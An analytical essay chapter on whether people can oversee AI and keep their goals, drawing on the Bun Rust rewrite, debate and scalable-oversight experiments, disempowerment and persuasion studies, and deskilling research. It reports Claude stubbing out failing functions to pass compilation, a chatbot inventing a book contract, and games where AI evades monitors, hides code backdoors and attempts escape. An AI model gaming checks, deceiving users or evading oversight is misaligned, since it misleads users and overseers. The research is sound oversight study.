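Engineers rarely have a formal statement of everything a product should do, so they rely heavily on tests. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes an unusually large example. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that developers use to build and run JavaScript software. It contained 535,496 lines of code in a language called Zig. He wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had made Bun crash. He estimates that this would have taken three engineers about a year by hand. With a pre-release Claude model, it took 11 days and one supervising engineer. (Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun.)

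About 64 copies of Claude worked at once at the busiest times. One copy translated some code, and at least two others looked for faults in it. The reviewing copies saw the changed code but none of the translating copy's reasoning, and they were told to assume the code was wrong. They caught, for example, code that the compiler had accepted but that would have freed the same memory twice.

Sumner could not have read everything. The change added just over a million lines, and reading one line per second without sleep would have taken nearly 12 days, longer than the whole project. He read a lot of the code, watched how the reviewers were doing and changed the instructions when something went wrong. For example, when he wanted the code to compile, Claude began putting empty stand-ins in place of functions that caused errors and writing long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the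 reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and Claude stopped doing both within hours.

Sumner's main evidence that the new version worked was Bun's test suite. The tests are written in TypeScript, so the same ones could run on both the Zig and Rust versions. On one Linux system they made 1,386,826 checks. He didn't skip or delete any tests, and he merged the new code only after every test had passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

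This was good evidence that the new program behaved like the old one in the situations the tests covered, but not elsewhere. By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the rewrite had introduced. One fault broke a feature for some users but not in developers' debug builds, because a necessary instruction was inside a check that Rust leaves out of the version it builds for users. Another was a leftover placeholder that cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, fewer than some real projects needed. The September release notes, *Bun v1.4.1*, list at least five more faults that first appeared in version 1.4.0, although that version included many other changes that could have caused them.

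Prisma, which runs its customers' software on Bun, independently tested both versions with a script that had exposed a memory leak. The old version passed 900 MiB of memory after about 96 rounds, while the Rust version peaked at about 118 MiB over 4,096 rounds.

Sumner directed this project in a fairly strong sense. He chose the goal and the method, noticed when the work was going wrong, and could have thrown it all away. But he had two advantages that people in the dependent civilisation might lack. First, he could check the new program against the old one, whereas a new bridge has no earlier version to match. If AI systems write both a design and its tests, they can build the same misunderstanding into both. Second, he knew the original code well, and found that anyone who understood it could understand the translation. He was therefore checking work that people could have done slowly,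 which is easier than checking work that nobody could have done.

### Debate before a weaker judge

When people can't follow the work, they could have AI systems argue about it. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems defend opposing answers in front of a judge who knows less than either of them.

Suppose the safety case for a bridge has 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and the judge has time to check only one. A random pick has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the error. If an opposing AI system knows that step 614 assumes too low a wind speed, it can direct her there, and she only has to compare one number with the weather records. Debate, like the factorisation, relies on checking an answer being easier than finding it. For debate to work, the opponent must be able to find the error and have a reason to reveal it, and the judge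 must be able to assess the disputed step. It works less well when the error lies in the overall approach rather than in any single step.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how well weaker AI models can supervise stronger ones. They set up four games between a *Guard*, which tries to supervise, and a *Houdini*, which tries to evade supervision. Many different models played both roles. From the results, Engels and colleagues gave each model separate ratings as a Guard ($E_G$) and as a Houdini ($E_H$) in each game, using the Elo system from chess. The Guard's chance of winning is then

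$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

The Guard wins half the games if the ratings are equal, and one game in 11 if the Houdini is 400 points ahead.

They also worked out how these ratings rise with a model's general ability, which they measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. The table gives their estimates for a Houdini 400 points above the Guard in general ability, a gap at which people would prefer the stronger model's answers about ten times out of 11.

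| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success | Success by playing at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As five villagers, identify the player who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% | Almost none |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is defending the right answer | 51.7% | 50% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that the Houdini has hidden in a program | 10.0% | Almost none |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company in a role-play | 9.4% | Almost none |

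Supervision seems to work best in the debate game, but the judge does only slightly better there than a coin toss would. In the other three games, supervision mostly fails.

These percentages come from fitted curves, and the actual match results were sometimes more encouraging. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest Houdinis did little better than 50% against the weakest Guards. More capable Houdinis wrote more working backdoors but didn't hide them any better. On three of the four sets of debate questions, more capable judges were more accurate, but more capable debaters had no advantage. If this holds for stronger systems, improving the judge could be worthwhile even when the debaters are extremely persuasive.

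The experiments have other limits. The models were deceptive only because they were instructed to be, and they were much weaker than the best models of 2026. The judges were also AI models, so the results don't directly measure how well people would do.

### Who checks the checkers?

One objection is that this leads to a regress. If people can't tell whether a bridge design is sound, they can ask a second AI system, but then they need to know whether that system is reliable. Asking a third system about the second raises the same question.

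The Conversation article's author ran into a small version of this problem when, according to 24tv.ua, she asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the most prominent October results. The reply was that the result was a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. Another OpenAI model had produced the proof, and someone who can't follow the argument can't tell from this disagreement whether the proof is correct.

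Some researchers hope to deal with the regress by having people check a weak AI system and then use it to supervise a slightly stronger one, which would supervise a stronger one still. Engels and colleagues call this *nested scalable oversight*, and their estimates in the table already assume the best number of steps. Smaller steps are each safer, but every step has to succeed. If each of five steps works 90% of the time and failures are independent, the whole chain works only 59% of the time ($0.9^5 \approx 0.59$). Engels and colleagues found that extra steps can help a great deal when a game favours the Guard, but a single step seems best when it favours the Houdini.

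They also considered what happens if people have to repeat the process and can never recover from a failure. If each attempt fails with probability $p$ and attempts are a time $\tau$ apart, the chance of still being in control falls to a half after

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\log(1/2)}{\log(1-p)}\,\tau$$

If a new generation of AI systems arrives each year and each has a 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure reaches 50% after about 69 years. A civilisation that plans to rely on AI indefinitely would need much lower odds of failure, or a way to recover.

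However, the regress ends if it reaches something people can check for themselves. Nobody needs a second AI system to confirm that $89 \times 97 = 8{,}633$, and a Lean version of the disputed proof would settle whether it was valid, provided people had read the statement carefully.

People can also learn from AI systems that they can't fully check, if those systems have opposing incentives. A jury may not understand either side's expert witness, but each side has a reason to expose weaknesses in the other's case. This helps as long as false claims attract convincing objections more often than true ones do.

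Suppose that 10% of bridge designs have a serious flaw, and that an opposing AI system persuades the judge to reject 60% of flawed designs and 5% of sound ones. The share of flawed designs among those that she accepts is then

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.40}{0.10 \times 0.40 + 0.90 \times 0.95} \approx 0.045$$

The judge misses 40% of the flawed designs but still cuts the risk by more than half, from 10% to 4.5%. If the opponent colluded with the designer and objected to 5% of designs whether or not they had flaws, the risk would stay at 10%.

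The 60% and 5% are invented, but people could estimate the real rates without knowing which new designs have flaws. They can take a design that has worked for decades, damage it deliberately and see whether the checkers notice. Backdoor Code is a test of this type. Its main weakness is that planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, and Engels and colleagues admit that their backdoors were often obvious to people.

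Adding more checkers helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If two checkers each miss a fraction $m$ of faults, and $r$ is the correlation between their misses, both of them miss

$$m^2 + r\,m(1-m)$$

of the faults. When each misses 10%, both miss 1% if their mistakes are independent, 5.5% if the correlation is 0.5, and 10% if they always miss the same faults. In that last case, a hundred more identical checkers would make no difference.

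The reviewers in Sumner's project were all copies of Claude. Keeping them separate from the author meant that the author's reasoning could not influence them, but it could not remove blind spots that every copy shared. Most of the 19 faults came from code that looked the same in Zig and Rust but behaved differently. Copies of one model could easily miss such differences for the same reason, although human reviewers might have missed them too. Using models from different developers should help, but less than it seems to if they learned from much the same text.

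Checkers also need a reason to disagree with the system they are checking. Engels and colleagues note that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, which their experiments didn't test. To prevent this, people would have to reward a checker for exposing real faults and stop it from coordinating privately with the system it checks. They would also have to give it direct access to the evidence, because a checker that sees only the designer's summary can't find what the designer left out. A company that supplied both systems could lose sales whenever its checker found faults in its designer's work, so somebody else would need to choose and test the checker.

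Even excellent checkers would be of limited use for the reading policy. An opposing AI system could point out an arithmetic mistake or a study that the proposal ignored, and a judge could confirm either. But two honest AI systems might still disagree about what today's seven-year-olds will need at 40, and the judge would have no step she could check to decide between them. She could compare how well each system had predicted the effects of earlier policies, but that record would take decades to build. She would also have to weigh better reading against whatever else the children could be doing, and no proof or test can settle that.

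## Whether people's goals remain their own

People seem able to keep weighing better reading against an hour of play each day. They can decide what matters and leave AI systems to work out how to get it. On this view, people are in control if they choose the ends, even if AI systems do all the thinking about the means. The parents in the dependent civilisation would control its schools if they decided whether the schools should aim for better readers or happier children.

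This works well for someone who already knows what she wants, but less well when the same AI systems influence what people want. A parent deciding between reading and play will probably ask an AI system what children need, what other families have chosen and whether she is being too strict. If the answers favour reading, she may come to want what the schools were going to provide anyway. She has still chosen the goal, and nobody has forced her or lied to her. Whether she is in control depends on how strongly AI systems influence choices like hers, and on which kinds of influence take a choice away from the person making it.

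### Beliefs, values and actions

In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and three colleagues look for this kind of influence in real conversations. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments don't reflect her own values, or her actions conflict with those values.

Their example is a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI system might convince him that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. It might lead him, without his noticing, to rank jobs above wildlife when he really cares more about wildlife. Or he might know the facts and want to protect the forest but, short of time, submit an AI-written public comment that doesn't express his view.

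In the last case, he could still have written his own comment, but the definition concerns outcomes, not abilities. Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if the person needed it to see the world accurately or act on their values, so a sailor who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered. We therefore can't use the definition to determine whether people could still run their affairs if they tried.

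Sharma and colleagues studied about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". To protect privacy, the researchers read summaries of groups of similar conversations instead of the conversations themselves. The table uses Anthropic's published figures to show how often each rating occurred.

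| What the conversation could distort | A severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | The user routinely leaves moral judgments to Claude | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

These are rates of *potential* disempowerment, meaning that the conversation was of a kind that could distort someone's beliefs, values or actions. A doctor has similar potential because she controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what he knows about his illness, but most doctors don't misuse it. Signs of actual distortion were rarer, appearing in about 1 in 2,100 conversations for beliefs and 1 in 5,600 for actions. Some users, for example, sent a family member or former partner a message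 Claude had drafted, then came back to say they regretted it. The true rates are probably higher, because a user who regrets a message has little reason to return and tell Claude.

The ratings are also rough. The stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, even random ratings would be that close at least half the time. There is also no comparison with human advice. Friends, too, confirm each other's suspicions about bad boyfriends and dictate each other's text messages, and nobody knows how often their conversations would be rated "severe".

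The potential for disempowerment was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of use. Conversations about society and culture had a rate of roughly 5% and, according to Anthropic, the highest rate of apparent actual distortion, at about 0.65%. These figures are mildly reassuring about engineering in a civilisation that depends on AI, but less so about its elections.

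Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year, most sharply around June. A shift towards riskier subjects can't fully explain the rise, because the share also rose within those subjects. The researchers could not identify the cause. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or better models may have led to fewer complaints about simple failures, leaving personal conversations as a larger part of the sample.

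Users gave a thumbs up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to others. Their ratings were below average when there were signs that they had acted against their values, but stayed above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Unlike someone who regrets sending a message, someone with a false belief usually doesn't know that anything went wrong.

A developer that trained its models to earn good ratings might therefore train them to disempower people. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, which Anthropic uses in training to predict which answers people will prefer. For each of 360 made-up prompts that invited a disempowering answer, the model chose from up to 32 answers. Its choices were about as disempowering as answers picked at random. Judging by this test, ordinary training would not make the problem much worse, but would not fix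 it either.

Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which sells Claude, and the ratings came from Claude models. The other two helped write the *Gradual Disempowerment* paper. The team therefore had some reason to play down the problem and some reason to look for it. Outsiders can't easily repeat the work because only Anthropic has the conversations. The researchers did publish their rating instructions so that other companies could use them.

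These users asked Claude what to do or whether they were in the wrong, and usually accepted the answer. Anthropic stresses that they weren't passively manipulated. Asking for advice is a choice, so the results are harder to interpret as a loss of control. But this pattern suggests that AI systems could come to shape people's goals without trying to, simply by answering when asked.

### How well AI persuades

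AI systems can be much more influential when somebody instructs them to change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader. The team, mostly from Oxford University and the UK government's AI Security Institute, released its results in June and added a follow-up survey in September.

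In the main experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on British policy. They then exchanged text messages with a human or an AI model for a median of 14 minutes and rated their agreement again. The researchers chose the partner at random and didn't reveal whether it was human. The table shows how much further participants moved towards the position than people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

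| Persuader | Preparation or experience | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Around 10,000 career conversations (median) | 6.9 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | Four rounds against 1,154 entrants | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | Helped choose the issues, about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
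| Elite debaters after coaching | Practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place | 9.7 |
| AI models (average of the first two experiments) | Instructions to persuade by giving information | 13.9 |

The advantage seems to come largely from volume. The AI models wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of *accurate* claims did.

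Participants could barely tell when a persuader was giving them false information. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. A parent who asks about reading and play could hear 37 claims in fifteen minutes and feel well informed without knowing which were true.

The effect extended to real money, although the amounts were small. In another experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and an AI model increased it by 21.3 pence.

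Most of this influence faded. In a follow-up to the policy experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. A single conversation with an AI is therefore a weak way to give someone a new goal. But people in the dependent civilisation would talk to AI systems every day, and nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

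It is easy to exaggerate how new this is, because humans also change each other's minds. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. Suppose 60 of 100 voters oppose a new reservoir, the other 40 support it, and each opponent has one such conversation just before the vote. At these rates, the AI would win over 29 opponents, giving 69 votes in favour. The least persuasive group of humans would win over 14, giving 54 votes, which is also a majority.

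The bigger difference is how much labour persuasion needs. Talking to 10 million voters for 14 minutes each would take about 2.3 million hours, or roughly 1,300 people working full time for a year. Those people could refuse to argue for something they thought was monstrous, and the other side could hire people too. A government or company with a capable AI model would need hardly any of them. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that if every campaign uses the same few models, their developers gain power by deciding which positions the models will argue for.

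The experiments have limits beyond the artificial setting. Each participant heard from one side, but in an election an opposing AI could reply. They were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, and people may give more weight to a friend or a doctor they trust.

### Choices that only look open

Persuasion changes a view that somebody already has. But people make some of their most important choices before they know what they want. Sharma and colleagues' definition is hard to apply to these choices because it compares a person's judgments with values she is assumed to have already.

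Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, starts from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between three ways of entering a new life. A person *opts* if she faces a big and largely irreversible decision knowing it will change her and rule out other lives. She *drifts* if she takes many small steps without realising they commit her to something. She is *converted*, in Ji's sense of the term, if pressure moves her into a new outlook without a real choice. The *illusion of opting* occurs when someone seems to be opting but is actually drifting or being converted.

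Ji's most striking case is a security guard in Guangdong, China, who worked 12-hour shifts and wrote poems. A chatbot praised his poems for months, then claimed to have negotiated a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan. It told him to meet an agent at a real place in his town to sign the contract. He prepared carefully, but nobody came. He later printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took them by train to the chatbot company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation.

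The guard could at least find out that the contract didn't exist. Another of Ji's examples is a student who picks computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, while AI is also automating the simpler programming jobs that graduates used to start in. Nobody has told the student anything false, and more accurate predictions would only partly help her. Even if she knew what her salary would be at 30, she wouldn't know whether she would care about software by then, because several years of studying it will change what she cares about.

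People have always drifted into their lives. A miller's son who became a miller had less choice than a student with an AI career adviser, and he may have been happy anyway. Ji accepts that families, teachers, markets and stories always shape what people hope for. The complaint about AI is that it can compress these slow, conflicting influences into one confidently worded plan before the person has had time to try things, be disappointed and change her mind. Ji expects this to hurt disadvantaged people most. A student without well-informed parents may have no other advice to weigh against an AI system's suggestion.

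Ji's argument is conceptual and Ji doesn't measure how often the illusion occurs, but it could happen to a whole society. The citizens of the dependent civilisation may have voted on many separate proposals to use AI in hospitals, schools and ministries, each with a favourable forecast, without ever being asked whether they wanted to live in a dependent civilisation. By the time they thought to ask, they might have become people who couldn't imagine living any other way.

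### Wanting what is on offer

A society can lose a goal without anyone arguing against it. Suppose an AI-run health service stops offering home visits by doctors because clinics are cheaper. In the first year, 40% of patients say they want home visits, and 60% are satisfied with the service. The booking system doesn't list home visits, children grow up without seeing one, and patients who remember them get tired of asking. After 30 years, only 3% of patients want home visits and 97% are satisfied, even though the service hasn't changed since the first year.

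Philosophers call wants that change in this way *adaptive preferences*. Jon Elster gave the classic account in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might, because the fox neither chooses to change its mind nor notices that it has. The weaker party in Emerson's theory of power adapts similarly when it starts to value whatever makes giving in less painful.

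Patients might also have stopped wanting home visits for a good reason, such as learning that clinics catch more illnesses. The satisfaction figures would be the same either way, but offering home visits again would help distinguish the two explanations. If 35% of patients soon asked for them, most had probably adapted to not having them. If hardly anyone did, they might have learned that clinics were better or forgotten what a home visit was like.

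Adaptive preferences make it harder to tell whether AI systems are serving people well. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss gains from a well-informed subordinate in proportion to $a$, the probability that they prefer the same project. Suppose that $a$ for patients and their AI systems rises from 0.6 to 0.97 over 30 years. This could mean that the AI systems have learned what patients want, or that patients have learned to want what the AI systems provide. An AI system rewarded for satisfying people has no incentive to favour the first over the second unless its designers add one, and changing the patients may be easier. It also becomes harder to investigate Kulveit and colleagues' worry that culture could drift away from human interests, because the drift would change the values of the people judging it.

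### Whose goal is it?

People's goals can be their own even if something outside them caused those goals. Parents, teachers, advertisers and friends shape what everyone wants, and a person nobody had influenced would have hardly any goals. A useful test of whether people's goals are their own has to distinguish a good teacher's influence from a cult's.

One test is whether people endorse a goal on reflection. Harry Frankfurt's article *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) describes an unwilling addict, who wants a drug but wants not to act on that desire. He doesn't identify with the desire. By contrast, a woman who came to love chemistry because of a charismatic teacher can think about it for years and still be glad. This test allows outside influence, and it fits the users who regretted sending Claude's messages.

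Anthropic uses a version of this test. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour the company intends Claude to have. Under its standard, reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code, for example, may not want to learn how to write it. The standard seems sensible for code, and it would also count against an AI system that kept lonely users talking in a way they would later resent.

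The test of what a person would endorse on reflection is harder to apply to a life or a civilisation. Mor, Abend and colleagues note in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that the constitution's primary audience is Claude itself. Claude therefore has to guess what a person would endorse if she reflected, usually from a single conversation and before she has done so. If Claude guesses well, it could protect her from a habit she would regret, but a bad guess would replace her values with Claude's idea of them.

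The other weakness of endorsement is that influence can change how people reflect as well as what they want. A cult member who reflects on his devotion will endorse it, because the cult has also taught him how to judge it. The patients who no longer want home visits would probably endorse their new preference. Quick ratings are not the same as reflection, but the users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and still gave a thumbs up show how people can continue to approve when the error affects their judgment.

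Another test therefore looks at how the desire arose. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), the philosopher John Christman proposed asking whether a person would have resisted the process that gave her a desire if she had paid attention to that process. The chemist would probably not mind learning how her teacher had inspired her, but patients might well mind learning that they had stopped wanting home visits because a booking system never mentioned such visits.

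People rarely know where their wants came from, and a want that began for a poor reason can become their own. Someone who took up running to impress a colleague may now love it for its own sake. Disclosing AI's role may also help less than one would hope. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research that did not find that labeling AI-written messages made them less persuasive. A patient who wondered why she no longer wanted home visits would probably ask an AI system to explain it.

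It may be easier to check whether people have independent sources of information and advice, because this doesn't require examining a person's thoughts or reconstructing her history. The political scientist Robert Dahl counted alternative sources of information among the things a large democracy needs. A cult fails this test because it cuts members off from outsiders, whereas a good teacher sends students to the library. A parent who asked a grandmother, a teacher and two AI systems from different companies about reading and play would at least hear some disagreement.

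People may have access to other sources without using them. In conversations where people relied on Claude at least moderately, Sharma and colleagues found that most users had some support from other people, but a notable number dismissed therapy or family as inadequate. About a quarter had no working support besides Claude. The sources must also be independent of one another. If the grandmother and the teacher both asked the same AI system the parent uses, the parent has heard the same opinion from all three.

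Education could make people better at using independent sources. Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, suggests letting students experience AI failures, such as flattery or an invented reference, in a safe setting so that they recognise them later. The idea comes from misinformation research, including an experiment that showed 90-second videos about manipulation techniques to about 5.4 million YouTube users. Viewers were better at spotting those techniques afterwards. Komissarov acknowledges that nobody has tested whether this works for AI. It would also do little to help people notice an option that AI systems never mention, since there is no false claim to spot.

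All these tests become harder when people reflect with the help of AI, though such help isn't always a problem. A friend who asks good questions can help someone work out what she thinks, and an AI system could do the same. Sharma and colleagues gave a rating of "none" to conversations in which Claude helped users clarify their own values and offered several points of view. But suppose a woman asks an AI system whether she relies on it too much. If the system shaped her desire to rely on it, its answer is not independent evidence about that desire, even if the answer is honest.

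A society could partly get around this by choosing a few hundred citizens at random and giving half of them a month to discuss home visits with one another, using books and records but no AI. The other half would discuss the same question with AI systems. If 40% of the first group ended up wanting home visits and only 5% of the second did, AI would clearly have affected what people wanted. This wouldn't show which group was right, since AI might have told the second group something true and important about clinics. Agreement between the groups would be only mildly reassuring, because both would have grown up in a world where AI systems wrote most of the books.

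## Taking control back

Suppose the citizens who discussed home visits without using AI decide they want the visits back. The government could tell the AI systems that run the health service to offer home visits again, or replace them with another company's systems. It could also have people run the service, if it can find enough who know how to plan the rounds, order the drugs and read the scans.

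One rule for such cases, that handing work to AI does no harm as long as people can take it back, is appealing but ambiguous. A company that hires an outside accountant, for example, still controls its money if it can end the contract. With AI, "taking it back" could mean any of the government's three options, and a society can have some of them without the others.

### New rules, new suppliers or no AI

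The islanders with three spare suppliers could change the rules and the supplier but couldn't balance the grid by hand. They didn't seem disempowered, which suggests that people don't always need to be able to manage without AI to avoid disempowerment.

They would miss the ability to run things without AI if every supplier had built its system on the same AI model and the model failed in very cold weather. A new supplier's system would have the same fault, and a failing system couldn't carry out new instructions. Being able to run something without AI therefore protects against faults that all the available AI systems share, which could include misalignment.

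The other options have conditions too. New rules help only if AI systems follow them and people can tell whether they do. A rival supplier needs the customer's data and enough computers to take on the work, which is hard to arrange if one system runs half the country's hospitals.

The cost of taking control back also matters. Suppose the AI system that runs a country's payments overcharges it by 0.1% of national income a year. If switching to a fair rival costs 0.05% of a year's income, the country recovers the money in six months. If there is no rival and the country has to spend 2% of a year's income building a system that people can run, it needs 20 years to break even, or longer if the new system is more expensive to operate. Most governments in that position would probably keep paying the overcharge, as Emerson's theory of power would predict.

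Sienicki and Sienicki describe how this could happen inside an organisation. The organisation may keep its legal authority over an AI system and physical access to the machines, but find it harder and harder to intervene because it has no workable alternative to the system.

### How the ability disappears

People can lose the ability to work without AI even if nobody forgets anything. Imagine a profession in which careers last 40 years and workers' ages are evenly spread, so that one worker in 40 retires each year and a newcomer takes the place. AI takes over the work, and the schools stop teaching anyone to do it unaided. After $t$ years, the share of workers who have the skill is

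$$1 - \frac{t}{40}$$

The share of workers with the skill falls to 75% after 10 years, 50% after 20 and zero after 40. The profession could lose the ability to take the work back much sooner. If doing it by hand requires at least 30% of the workforce, there are too few skilled workers after 28 years. In year 35, one worker in eight still nominally has the skill, but these workers, the only people who could teach it, are all within five years of retirement and may not have used it for 35 years.

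Preventing this may be fairly cheap. If one newcomer in ten learned to do the work unaided from the start, the skilled share would fall to 10% after 40 years and stay there, which might be enough to run the most important services and train others. However, a firm that trained these people would pay the whole cost, while others would get much of the benefit. Competition would push firms to stop training them, so the government would probably have to pay for the training or make it compulsory.

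The calculation assumes that workers keep a skill until they retire, but unused skills fade. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, a systematic review, reports that skill at emergency airway management declines four to six months after training, whereas skill at inserting dialysis catheters lasts more than a year. One earlier review found that practitioners had not completely lost their skills after gaps of four months to two years, but another reported a complete loss of simulated shoulder surgery skills after six months. Most of this research is on novices and recent graduates, so experienced practitioners might keep their skills longer.

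Organisations also get rid of what skilled people would need to take back control. A hospital that keeps paper forms, a spare control room and a yearly drill pays for them every year but doesn't need them in most years. An AI system asked to cut costs could honestly recommend dropping all three.

### Evidence from doctors, programmers and pilots

The best-known evidence that AI erodes skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that began using an AI tool that marks suspicious spots on the screen, on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the tool arrived and the three months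 after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

That is a large drop for three months, and lost skill may not be the whole explanation. The patients before and after were different people. The centres also got much busier, from 795 examinations to 1,382 including those with AI, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they could take more patients from the waiting list. Hurried doctors may miss more. Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study didn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which can strongly affect what they find.

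Even with the tool switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a smaller share than before they started using it, although this difference could be due to chance. Perhaps they had become too inattentive for the tool to make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas.

A newer Norwegian trial more closely resembles people taking a task back. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 doctors perform 5,013 colonoscopies, first without an AI tool, then with it, and then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

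| | Before AI | With AI | After losing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's unaided performance changed significantly. The apparent gain among the less experienced doctors almost disappears once the analysis allows for differences between individual doctors. Some doctors did few of the later examinations (three did 25 or fewer in the last phase), so the trial could have missed a modest effect. For experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. Budzyń and colleagues estimated a 31% fall, though for adenomas rather than polyps.

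Pedersen and colleagues suggest both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had given it up, so any loss of skill may be temporary. They also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection didn't decline after AI arrived. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls that result reassuring, but Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve over three years anyway.

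All 13 Norwegian doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, and they worked without AI in its first phase. Someone who learns with AI from the beginning may have no unaided skill to return to. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who started with AI did better in later colonoscopies, which suggests that AI can also help people learn. But the study covered only six doctors and used existing records instead of assigning training at random.

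Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, did use random assignment. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a software library that none of them had used before. Half could ask an AI assistant for explanations or finished code. On a 27-point quiz taken afterwards without AI, the AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, and it hadn't completed the tasks significantly faster. The largest gap was in questions about finding errors, perhaps because the people without AI had made more errors and had to fix them. This is worrying if people are expected to supervise AI-written code, since they need to be able to find its errors.

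How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Four participants had it write everything and averaged 39% on the quiz, while seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it about that code averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions. The experiment also tested knowledge minutes after a short task, which isn't the same as years of experience. (Tamkin works at Anthropic, so the result isn't in his employer's commercial interest.)

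The researchers had trouble getting people to work without AI. In an early pilot, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without it used it anyway. In the next pilot, about a quarter did, despite stricter warnings. If it is hard to stop people using AI for an hour in a paid experiment, a hospital that orders its staff to practise without it may have similar trouble.

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the pilots were still good at scanning the instruments and controlling the plane by hand, even though they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their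 position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. Casner told Inside Science that pilots lose these skills if they don't use them.

*Flying the Needles (2016)* is less encouraging about flying by hand. In it, 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach manually, and their accuracy differed significantly between groups with different levels of practice and training. The groups were short-haul and long-haul captains and first officers, who also differ in age and seniority, so practice may not explain the whole difference. Small errors in following a flight path can also fit Casner and colleagues' finding that the basic skill survives.

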